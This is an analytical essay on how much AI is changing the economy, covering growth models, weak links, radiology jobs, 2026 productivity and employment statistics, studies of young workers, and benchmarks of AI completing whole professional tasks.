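A dramatic improvement can also have little effect if it applies to only a small part of the economy. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that, in an efficient economy, a small improvement in one activity raises total factor productivity by the size of the improvement multiplied by the activity's share of output. If AI makes an activity 10% more productive and that activity makes up 3% of the economy, total factor productivity rises by 0.3%.

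The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this theorem in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. In the experiments he relied on, AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the average saving in total cost was 14.4%.

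4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

On these figures, AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.66% over a whole decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

Most of the inputs are out of date because models have improved. Researchers made the 20% estimate in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to what AI agents can do profitably in an office. The 27% averaged experiments with early ChatGPT and with a customer-service assistant from the GPT-3 generation. Both tools helped people with their work, but neither could do much of it alone. If AI were worth using on 20% of all tasks and cut their cost by 28.8%, twice Acemoglu's figure, the same multiplication would give 5.8%, nearly nine times his result. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel already disputed some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024 and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year.

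The method also leaves out AI's effect on research and development. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but dismisses this one in a single sentence. If more fields could make discoveries by using large amounts of computing power, that alone might double productivity growth. The objection is stronger now that AI has begun proving famous theorems, though a theorem doesn't raise output until someone finds a use for it.

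Hulten's theorem also only approximates the effects of small changes, so it is least reliable for the large ones that interest people most. Electricity sales come to less than 2% of American output, so the theorem implies that generating electricity 10% more efficiently would raise output by less than 0.2%. But losing electricity altogether would reduce output by far more than 2%. To estimate the effects of changes that large, economists need a model of how different kinds of work depend on each other.

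### The tasks that hold up the rest

A desktop computer today gives its user about 100 million times as many transistors as a user had in the 1970s. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which one to invert.

Economists call such a bottleneck a weak link. Aghion, Jones and Jones asked how AI would affect growth if it automated more of the production of goods and services, and how this could fit with growth rates that have stayed roughly constant. They found that bottlenecks might hold growth down, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

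In a simple version of the model, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts, *x*, that each of *n* equally important tasks produces:

output = *n* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*ₙ)

If every task produces 1, output is 1. If AI then makes half the tasks infinitely productive, their terms in the sum fall to zero, which halves the sum and doubles output. If AI does the same for 90% of the tasks, output rises tenfold. The remaining 10% then limits output, however good AI becomes at the rest.

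This calculation assumes that workers whose tasks AI has taken over do nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally good at them, output would quadruple in the first case and rise a hundredfold in the second. Retraining and moving between jobs take time, so in each case output could start near the original estimate and rise towards the higher one.

The results also depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. The harmonic mean corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, and at any value below 1, output stops if any one task stops. The table shows the rise in output at different elasticities, assuming no workers move between tasks.

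| Elasticity | AI makes half of tasks unlimited | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 10,000 times | 100 million times |

So two economists can agree that weak links exist and still disagree completely about how much they matter. But even an elasticity of 0.5 limits the gains from a sector that is a small share of output. Software is about 2% of American output, so at that elasticity an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer, if it didn't also speed up other tasks.

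In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to put realistic numbers into a model of this kind. They found that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks in question. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines and workers had improved as they did, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. This figure is less reliable than it looks, because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic". Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

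In their model, delay also has a less obvious cause. A cost-conscious firm will replace a worker with a machine as soon as the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes later, as the machine improves. If it improves by 3 percentage points a year, it would be about a quarter cheaper than the worker after ten years. But AI has been getting cheaper much faster, and a new model that suddenly did a job for a tenth of a worker's pay would bring a large gain at once.

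In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth speeds up because automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth still reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite, but not until around 2060, when machines have taken over the last weak links.

Weak links can make harm arrive sooner than benefits, because breaking one link is enough to ruin a chain, while improving one does little to strengthen it. In Jones's example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system long before AI had automated enough other work to make people rich.

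### Radiologists, ten years after Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists immediately. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and both deadlines have passed.

Hinton was partly right about capability. In 2017 researchers at Stanford reported that their model CheXNet could detect pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than the radiologists they compared it with. In a later Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, AI support reduced the work of reading scans by 44% and helped find more cancers. In the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025, Deena Mousa counted more than 700 radiology models that American regulators had cleared.

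But hospitals wanted more radiologists. Mousa reported that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were also at a record high. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by about 36% over the same period, so the real increase was about 9%. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI widely, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than at the time of Hinton's forecast.

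Capability can run ahead of change partly because new tools spread slowly. In medical imaging, most cleared AI tools look for one kind of problem in one kind of image, so a hospital needs many of them and still has gaps. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when it moves to a hospital with different patients or scanners. Insurers and regulators have also been reluctant to let software make a diagnosis without a doctor.

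Radiologists also do work that would limit the gains from automating image interpretation. Mousa cites a study of radiologists at three hospitals, which found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and colleagues, supervising scans and teaching. If AI did all the interpretation instantly and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6 times as many patients. But if the number of scans also rose by 56%, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before. Such a rise is quite possible, since the use of imaging grew by about 60% between 2000 and 2008, after digital images replaced film and made radiologists faster.

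Higher pay doesn't show that AI made radiologists more valuable, because the population was ageing and doctors were ordering more scans for other reasons. The figures do show that a machine's success at a profession's best-known task is weak evidence that the profession is about to shrink. Treating a capability milestone as an impact milestone can also do harm. Radiology training takes about five years, so if American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice starting in 2017, their shortage of radiologists would now be larger by roughly 5,000.

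Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He could still be right about the jobs too. Most tools hospitals had adopted by 2025 were narrow, and a general system that could write the report, answer the surgeon's questions and check the patient's history would take over much more of the other 64%.

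### Why AI could spread faster

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That seems right as a matter of logic. Electricity and computers tell us how long people took to adopt two technologies that couldn't help them do it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker". Companies already know how to use remote workers, who get an account, some instructions and a manager. An AI that could join in the same way wouldn't need a new factory or even new software. GPT-6 Astra can operate ordinary programs through the screen, which removes one of the obstacles to working this way.

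Suppose a company loses 20% of its remote staff each year and fills every vacancy with AI. Without dismissing anyone, it would have replaced 49% of those staff after three years and 67% after five. This would be much faster than replacing factories as they wear out, but it assumes that AI could do the whole of each job.

AI might also do much of the adoption work. It could connect old databases, write training material and test new procedures before anyone relies on them. A careful review by a model might have flagged the use of antibiotic prescriptions as an input to Epic's sepsis tool. AI companies have gone furthest in building their work around AI and may already be getting a large speedup from it.

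Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, so AI will have to learn it separately in each industry and sometimes in each company. Privacy rules and worries about sharing sensitive data slow this down. But new employees face the same problem and usually learn the job within months. If AI could learn from experience as they do, one copy could pass on what it learned to every other copy in the company. The disagreement is partly about whether AI can learn on the job, which researchers can test.

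The comparison with electricity also raises a doubt about the gains from drop-in AI workers. A company that replaces a clerk with AI and changes nothing else is doing what the Taftville mill did when it replaced an engine with a motor. Such replacements were the quick part of electrification, and most of the gains came later. But power was only a few per cent of a factory's costs, while wages are more than half the costs of the whole economy. Even a simple swap could therefore matter a great deal if AI were much cheaper than the people it replaced.

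Growth forecasts differ widely as a result. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) contrasts AI researchers who expect large effects within decades or years with economists whose models suggest that output will be 4% higher by 2040. Coey attributes the gap largely to weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) criticises even the fastest of Jones's scenarios, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, and argues that earlier automation will raise it to at least 30%. The economy would double in less than six years at 13% growth and in less than three at 30%.

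New companies should give the earliest evidence about who is right, because they have no old procedures to protect. If firms that started with AI took large markets from established rivals within a few years, with far fewer staff, the slow spread of electrification would look like a poor guide to AI. If they grew and hired at the usual rate, the bottlenecks would have causes beyond the habits of old companies.

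## What do economic and social statistics show so far?

Transformative AI, in Karnofsky's sense, would bring a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Growth during the industrial revolution was slow by modern standards. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output grew by roughly 1.4% a year between 1780 and 1801 and 1.9% a year over the next three decades, while output per person grew by about half a per cent a year or less. The American economy regularly grows faster than that, so matching these rates today would not show that AI had become transformative.

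The period was revolutionary because growth had been much slower before it. Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, 0.9% between 1820 and 1870, and 2.1% between 1870 and 1913, which is roughly a sevenfold acceleration. World output now grows by about 3% a year, and a similar acceleration, rounded up to tenfold, would take it to 30%. Tom Davidson used this figure to define explosive growth in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, and several economists who study AI have used it since. Over a decade, world output rises by about a third at 3% a year and almost fourteenfold at 30%.

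The figure of 30% is a convention. World output has never grown by 10% a year, so even that would be extraordinary.

### The latest American figures

The US government has revised its estimates for the third quarter of 2026 sharply upwards.

| Third quarter of 2026 | First estimate | Revised | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, annual rate | 3.4% | 4.3% | 2.2% in the previous quarter |
| Labour productivity, annual rate | 3.6% | 4.9% | 2.1% in the previous quarter |
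| Labour productivity, over the year | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.2% a year since 1947 |

Output per hour rose by about 1.2% in three months. An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The productivity figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and cover businesses outside farming.

The quarterly rate of 4.9% was the highest since 2020, but productivity is volatile from one quarter to the next (Mutikani, Reuters, 2026). GDP is volatile too, and grew at an annual rate of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Over the four quarters to September 2026, the economy grew by roughly 2.2%. Even with inflation of nearly 4% added, that is well short of the 9% to 10% a year implied by the Anthropic projection that Clark quoted in Bangkok.

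Productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But the faster period includes almost three years before ChatGPT existed, and growth has only returned to about its long-run average. If AI were responsible for the whole difference between the latest year's 2.4% and the earlier 1.5%, ten years at the higher rate would leave output per hour about 9% higher than it would otherwise be. That gain would be valuable, but it would fall far short of a new industrial revolution.

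Businesses achieved the third quarter's growth without any increase in hours worked, and Mutikani reports that employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing labour, but also if demand had risen faster than managers predicted and they had not yet hired to meet it.

Workers received 52.7% of the value of output, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. Over the year, output per hour rose 2.4%, while hourly pay and benefits, adjusted for consumer prices, rose only 0.7%. The labour share has been falling since about 2000, so AI didn't start the decline, and a further fall might not show that people are becoming obsolete.

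### Growth from building AI

A data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, whether or not anyone later puts it to good use. Much of the recent growth is of this kind, but its size is easy to exaggerate if imports are ignored. If an American company spends $300 million on a building and its power supply and $700 million on servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion, but GDP rises by only $300 million because the national accounts subtract imports.

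The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to choose which spending to count. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve Board staff, adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusts for trade in computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that, by this measure, AI investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts.

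In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, shows that the answer depends on the method. For the year to the second quarter of 2026, technology investment accounted for 50% of growth on a broad definition that includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Counting only computers, software and data centres reduced the share to 44%, and subtracting net imports reduced it to 36%. Knightley estimates AI's share at about a third, because some technology spending has nothing to do with AI.

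Growth would not necessarily have been a third lower without AI, because some of the money and labour that went into the AI boom would have gone into houses and factories. Other business investment fell year on year for six quarters in a row up to early 2026, and Knightley thinks technology spending displaced some of it. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that data centres were displacing home building in the third quarter, when investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4%.

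AI also affects growth through the stock market. Household financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since ChatGPT came out, and Knightley assumes people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. This gives about $500 billion of additional spending since late 2022, or roughly $144 billion a year. The estimate errs on the high side because it attributes the entire rise in wealth to AI. This spending depends on what investors expect AI to do, so it would occur even if they turned out to be wrong.

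### Growth from using AI

If AI helps people do their jobs, output per hour should rise in the businesses that use it. Growth accounting is the standard way to look for the cause of a rise in productivity. Suppose output per hour rises by 2.4% and capital (equipment, buildings and software) per hour rises by 3%. If capital earns 45% of income, the extra capital explains 3% × 0.45, or 1.35 percentage points, of the rise in output per hour. If workers' skills haven't changed, the remaining 1.05 points are growth in total factor productivity.

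Neither number isolates AI's effect. The remainder includes every other improvement in how businesses work and any errors in the data. If a company gets more done because it bought AI servers, some of the benefit counts as extra capital instead of appearing in the remainder. Soto and colleagues add that output in many services is hard to measure. Statisticians often infer it from revenue, so if AI lets a law firm halve its prices and serve twice as many clients, statisticians may record no change unless they measure the fall in prices correctly.

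Another method compares industries. Soto and colleagues divide them into three groups by exposure to AI. The high group includes information, finance and professional services, and the low group includes construction, transport and hospitality. Productivity has grown faster in the high group, but it was already doing so before generative AI. Suppose productivity used to grow by 3% a year in software and 1% in construction. If those rates haven't changed, AI has made no visible difference, but if the software rate is now 5%, it may have. Soto and colleagues found fairly steady trends in all three groups and concluded in July 2026 that the evidence fitted "a buildout phase rather than the onset of broad-based displacement".

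The jump in productivity came after they wrote, and it might be the first sign of a larger change. Nonfinancial corporations raised output per hour by 5.0% over the year, about twice the rate for business as a whole, while manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1%. This could encourage someone who expects AI to help office work first, but the official figures don't separate heavy AI users from other companies, and one good year can have many causes.

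### Employment across the whole economy

If AI were taking over jobs on a large scale, the mix of occupations should be changing quickly. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks this mix by comparing the share of workers in each occupation at different times. For example, if clerks fell from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses rose from 5% to 7%, the mix would have shifted by two workers in every hundred. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes the first report, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix had changed slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had stayed steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to have come from them.

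Those data end in 2025, before the most capable AI agents. More recent payroll records give a similar overall picture. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. It sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. From November 2022 to June 2026, total employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%.

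*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a more worrying number from a study that used a different method. The study, by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in America than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The fall is real, but the 1.5 million figure depends on extending an old trend for almost seven years. Growth about 0.7 percentage points a year below that trend since 2019, for whatever reason, would produce the whole gap. The researchers mention high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

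Companies' own explanations aren't much more reliable. Knightley cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which reported that AI was the leading reason employers gave for job cuts in five consecutive months of 2026. But the firm also said that blaming AI can impress investors.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an effect is among people aged 22 to 25. In the ADP data, their employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

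The gap comes from reduced hiring, because young people in exposed jobs didn't start leaving or losing them at a higher rate than others. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use AI to learn or to improve their own work, employment is flat or rising. This difference is the best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why high interest rates would produce it.

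But some of the difference between occupations may reflect education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth (standard error 3.6). After they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell to 9.1 points (standard error 5.3). Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8.0 points (standard error 5.7), which is compatible with anything from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 3.

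Something else may have made life harder for graduates, and AI may only appear responsible because graduates do the jobs exposed to it. Or AI may have hurt graduates because it is so good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it was meant to measure. Comparing graduates in similar jobs at firms that did and did not adopt AI could help distinguish these explanations, but firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways too.

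Timing is also disputed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports that Iscenko and Millet (2026) found a larger fall in job postings for exposed occupations, but that it began in 2022. ChatGPT came out only on 30 November of that year. Iscenko and Millet conclude that the young workers' troubles are not early evidence of AI's effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge some earlier divergence, mainly around the pandemic, but reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This is a good answer to the claim that the gap is only a correction of pandemic hiring, but it can't rule out every other cause.

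The ADP firms are also larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace this difference mainly to education, health care and public administration in a summary of their findings, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

Even taken at face value, a gap of this size has little effect on total employment. The two most exposed groups accounted for 57% of the jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds, and that age group made up less than 10% of the sample. If young workers' employment in those two groups had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, the sample would have had at most 1.2% more jobs.

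### Graduates and the unemployed

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* is the most direct challenge to the idea that AI is shutting young people out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to study unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. They compared it with unemployment in the previous four summers, and among older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no statistically significant increase, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking as unemployed.

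Comparing summers with summers was important because unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, as so many of them have just left college. Knightley quotes a rate of 9.7% for graduates aged 20 to 24 in July 2026, compared with 2.7% for all graduates. A fair comparison for the 9.7% would be with July in earlier years.

Fairlie and Wu's result and the 19% gap can both be true. If a computer science graduate can't find a programming job and works in a café instead, employment falls in an exposed occupation without unemployment rising. Their study would miss that loss.

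Other studies did find a change in unemployment. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but weren't leaving or losing jobs at a faster rate. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo 2026) also found larger falls in job finding and job switching among highly exposed workers. A January analysis by the Dallas Fed linked exposure to lower employment only among young workers. It attributed this mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, such as from college, rather than to unemployed people taking longer to find jobs.

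AI exposure can't explain most of the weakness in hiring. In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso of the Richmond Fed found that job finding fell most among people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations, but that less exposed workers accounted for about half of the decline since mid-2023. They call AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor", which seems a fair reading of the employment evidence so far.

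### Users, software flaws and songs

More than a billion people now use AI. In the United States, Rubinton and Patro (2026) report in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* that 55% of people and 37% of workers used generative AI in August 2025, compared with about 40% of adults a year earlier. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that only 2% to 3% of households pay for AI, typically $20 to $30 a month. That comes to roughly $1 billion a year, in an economy of more than $30 trillion. Official surveys of firms also show adoption rising, especially at large firms, but Soto and colleagues note that most use remains shallow.

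Some activities have changed much faster than the economy. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, from the technology site Clubic (November 2026), reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Many of these flaws already existed in old programs, but AI made it easier to look for them. The count therefore depends on how much people search as well as on how many flaws software contains.

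Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. This share has barely changed, but the number of recorded flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled, to some 1,400 so far this year. Repairs have become a bottleneck. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers.

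Music streaming shows that a large increase in output can have little effect on use. The streaming service Deezer said in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but these tracks make up only 1% to 3% of streams. At three minutes each, one day's AI uploads would take about six months to play continuously. AI has made songs almost free to produce, but people have no more time to listen to them, and new songs have to compete with decades of old favourites.

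Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, since people can earn royalties by having bots play their own uploads. If that were still true, genuine listening to AI tracks would be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

AI tracks' share of streams is low partly because Deezer labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations. The count also leaves out songs by human musicians who used AI for part of the work, so AI could influence what people hear more than these figures show. But someone who looked only at uploads would conclude that AI had taken over half of music, even though it is hardly noticeable in streams. Streams are the better guide to social change because they are closer to what people do.

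### What GDP misses

GDP adds up what people pay for, so it leaves out most of the benefit of a free chatbot. If someone who used to pay an accountant $200 now gets equally good help from free software, GDP falls by $200 at first, although that person is better off. Similarly, a music subscription costs the same however many new songs are available, so GDP leaves out most of the benefit of the added choice.

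Economists can estimate the value of free services by asking how much money people would accept to give them up. Suppose 150 million Americans would each want $20 a month to stop using free AI. The value missing from GDP would be $36 billion a year, or about 0.1% of the total. For it to reach 1%, each of them would have to want about $170 a month. Some people surely would, particularly if they use AI for medical advice or to run a small business, but these unmeasured benefits would have to be very large to hide an industrial revolution from the statistics.

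GDP can also rise because of harm. If AI helps criminals break into more computers, companies will spend more on security, and some of that spending counts as output. GDP doesn't show who gains, so it could rise quickly while most people's incomes didn't grow.

### How large an effect would be visible by now?

Explosive growth would be obvious. At 30% a year, output would rise by almost 7% in a quarter, whereas American output rose by about 1% in the third quarter of 2026. Mass unemployment would be equally obvious. The Yale Budget Lab's method would detect disruption on that scale, although its researchers acknowledge in Brookings that it could miss smaller effects.

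Smaller effects are much harder to find. The government raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points in about a month, more than many economists expect AI to add in a year. Averaging over several years helps. If yearly productivity growth typically differs from its trend by 1.5 points by chance, a four-year average differs by about 0.75 points. AI would have to add around 1.5 points a year for four years before the change clearly stood out. A boost of half a point a year would eventually make the country considerably richer, but it could easily exist already without anyone being able to prove it.

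Employment studies have similar limits. As a rule of thumb, a study will usually detect an effect at least 2.8 times its standard error. By that rule, the ADP comparison of young workers would usually detect a difference of about 10 percentage points or more, or 15 after adjusting for education. The result for workers over 50 in the most exposed jobs was a shortfall of 0.9 points, with a standard error of 2.9. That rules out a collapse in their employment but is consistent with a loss of 6%.

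Better data or a larger effect could narrow these ranges. If productivity kept growing at 4.9% a year for another two years, chance would be a poor explanation, but economists would still have to show that AI was the cause.

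## How much complete work can AI do without people?

An AI that can do 19 of the 20 tasks in a job may still be unable to do the job. Someone has to decide what needs doing and whether the result is good enough, and a mistake in the middle can ruin everything after it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but adds that this definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

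Deciding what needs doing can be the hardest part of a job. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from a company that sells training services to AI developers, gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would meet the residence rule for excluding up to $250,000 of her gains from tax. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, because owners must have lived in the property for two of the five years before a sale. Anna didn't know to ask about this deadline, but a good accountant would have warned her about it in case the sale fell through.

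### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a job has 20 steps, an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole job right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Almost two jobs in three would fail. For 95% of jobs to succeed, the AI would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

Checking for errors and fixing them can improve these odds a lot. Suppose someone checks each step before the next begins, and whenever they find an error, the AI gets one more try, again with a 95% chance of success.

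| Share of errors the checker catches | Jobs that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 59% |
| 80% | 79% |
| All | 95% |

The timing of checks also matters. If a perfect checker looks only at the finished job and the AI starts again after every failure, it needs 2.8 attempts on average, or 56 steps of work. If the checker looks at every step, the AI needs only about 21. But if each step would take a person half an hour to do and ten minutes to check, people still spend 3 hours and 20 minutes checking a job that would have taken them ten hours to do. When a computer can do the checking, as it often can for software, the AI can keep trying without taking up people's time.

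The 36% figure depends heavily on errors being independent. If an AI completely misunderstands one job in 20 and does the others perfectly, it still gets 95% of steps right, but it also completes 95% of jobs, not 36%. Some evidence suggests that real errors are more like this. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer, from minutes of human work to weeks. If every hour of work carried the same independent risk, an AI that succeeded at 80% of one-hour tasks would succeed at only 11% of ten-hour ones. The 36% figure therefore shows how errors can accumulate, but it's a poor forecast of how a particular model will perform.

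### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on complete jobs that someone once paid a freelancer to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. According to Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, the median project took about 11.5 hours and paid $200. The average is at least 25 hours, so a few large projects account for much of the work.

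Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* came out in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or about six projects. Tech Brew (2025) reported that agents submitted corrupt or empty files, ignored parts of the instructions or produced shoddy work.

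By July 2026 the top rate was about six times higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (about 38 projects), 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a top rate of 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the top rate may well be higher today.

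The automation rate counts a $50 project and a $5,000 project equally, so if AI mostly succeeds at the small ones, it can do less than 15.8% of the work by value. On the other hand, the index doesn't count partial success, even though a client might accept a nearly finished animation and spend an hour fixing it. A second freelancer with the same brief wouldn't always match the first, so even a fully human-level AI would probably score below 100%.

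### Professional tasks, compared blind

AI models score much higher on OpenAI's GDPval. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) describes its roughly 1,300 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a presentation. Experts in the relevant occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. At launch in September 2025, the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had won or tied in 83%.

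That result is impressive because in most cases an expert thought the AI's work was at least as good as a colleague's. But someone had already defined the task and gathered the files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the RLI and a third benchmark. They expected progress on all three to accompany real usefulness, but concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could automate a whole digital profession.

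The choice of tasks is also debatable. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that a recreation worker who runs a camp may spend most of the day managing activities, while one at a city community centre mainly does scheduling and paperwork. A win rate also counts every loss equally, whether the AI's report was a little dull or would have led the client to break the law.

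OpenAI now reports scores on a second version of GDPval, which *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as internal, so newer results are harder for outsiders to check.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Programming has an unusually clear test of whether work is acceptable, which is whether the people who maintain a software project review a proposed change and merge it. Older coding benchmarks only checked whether a change passed automatic tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed such tests. If a model passed the tests on 60% of problems, maintainers might accept its code on only about 30%. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work after criticism, as human programmers routinely do,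 so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit.

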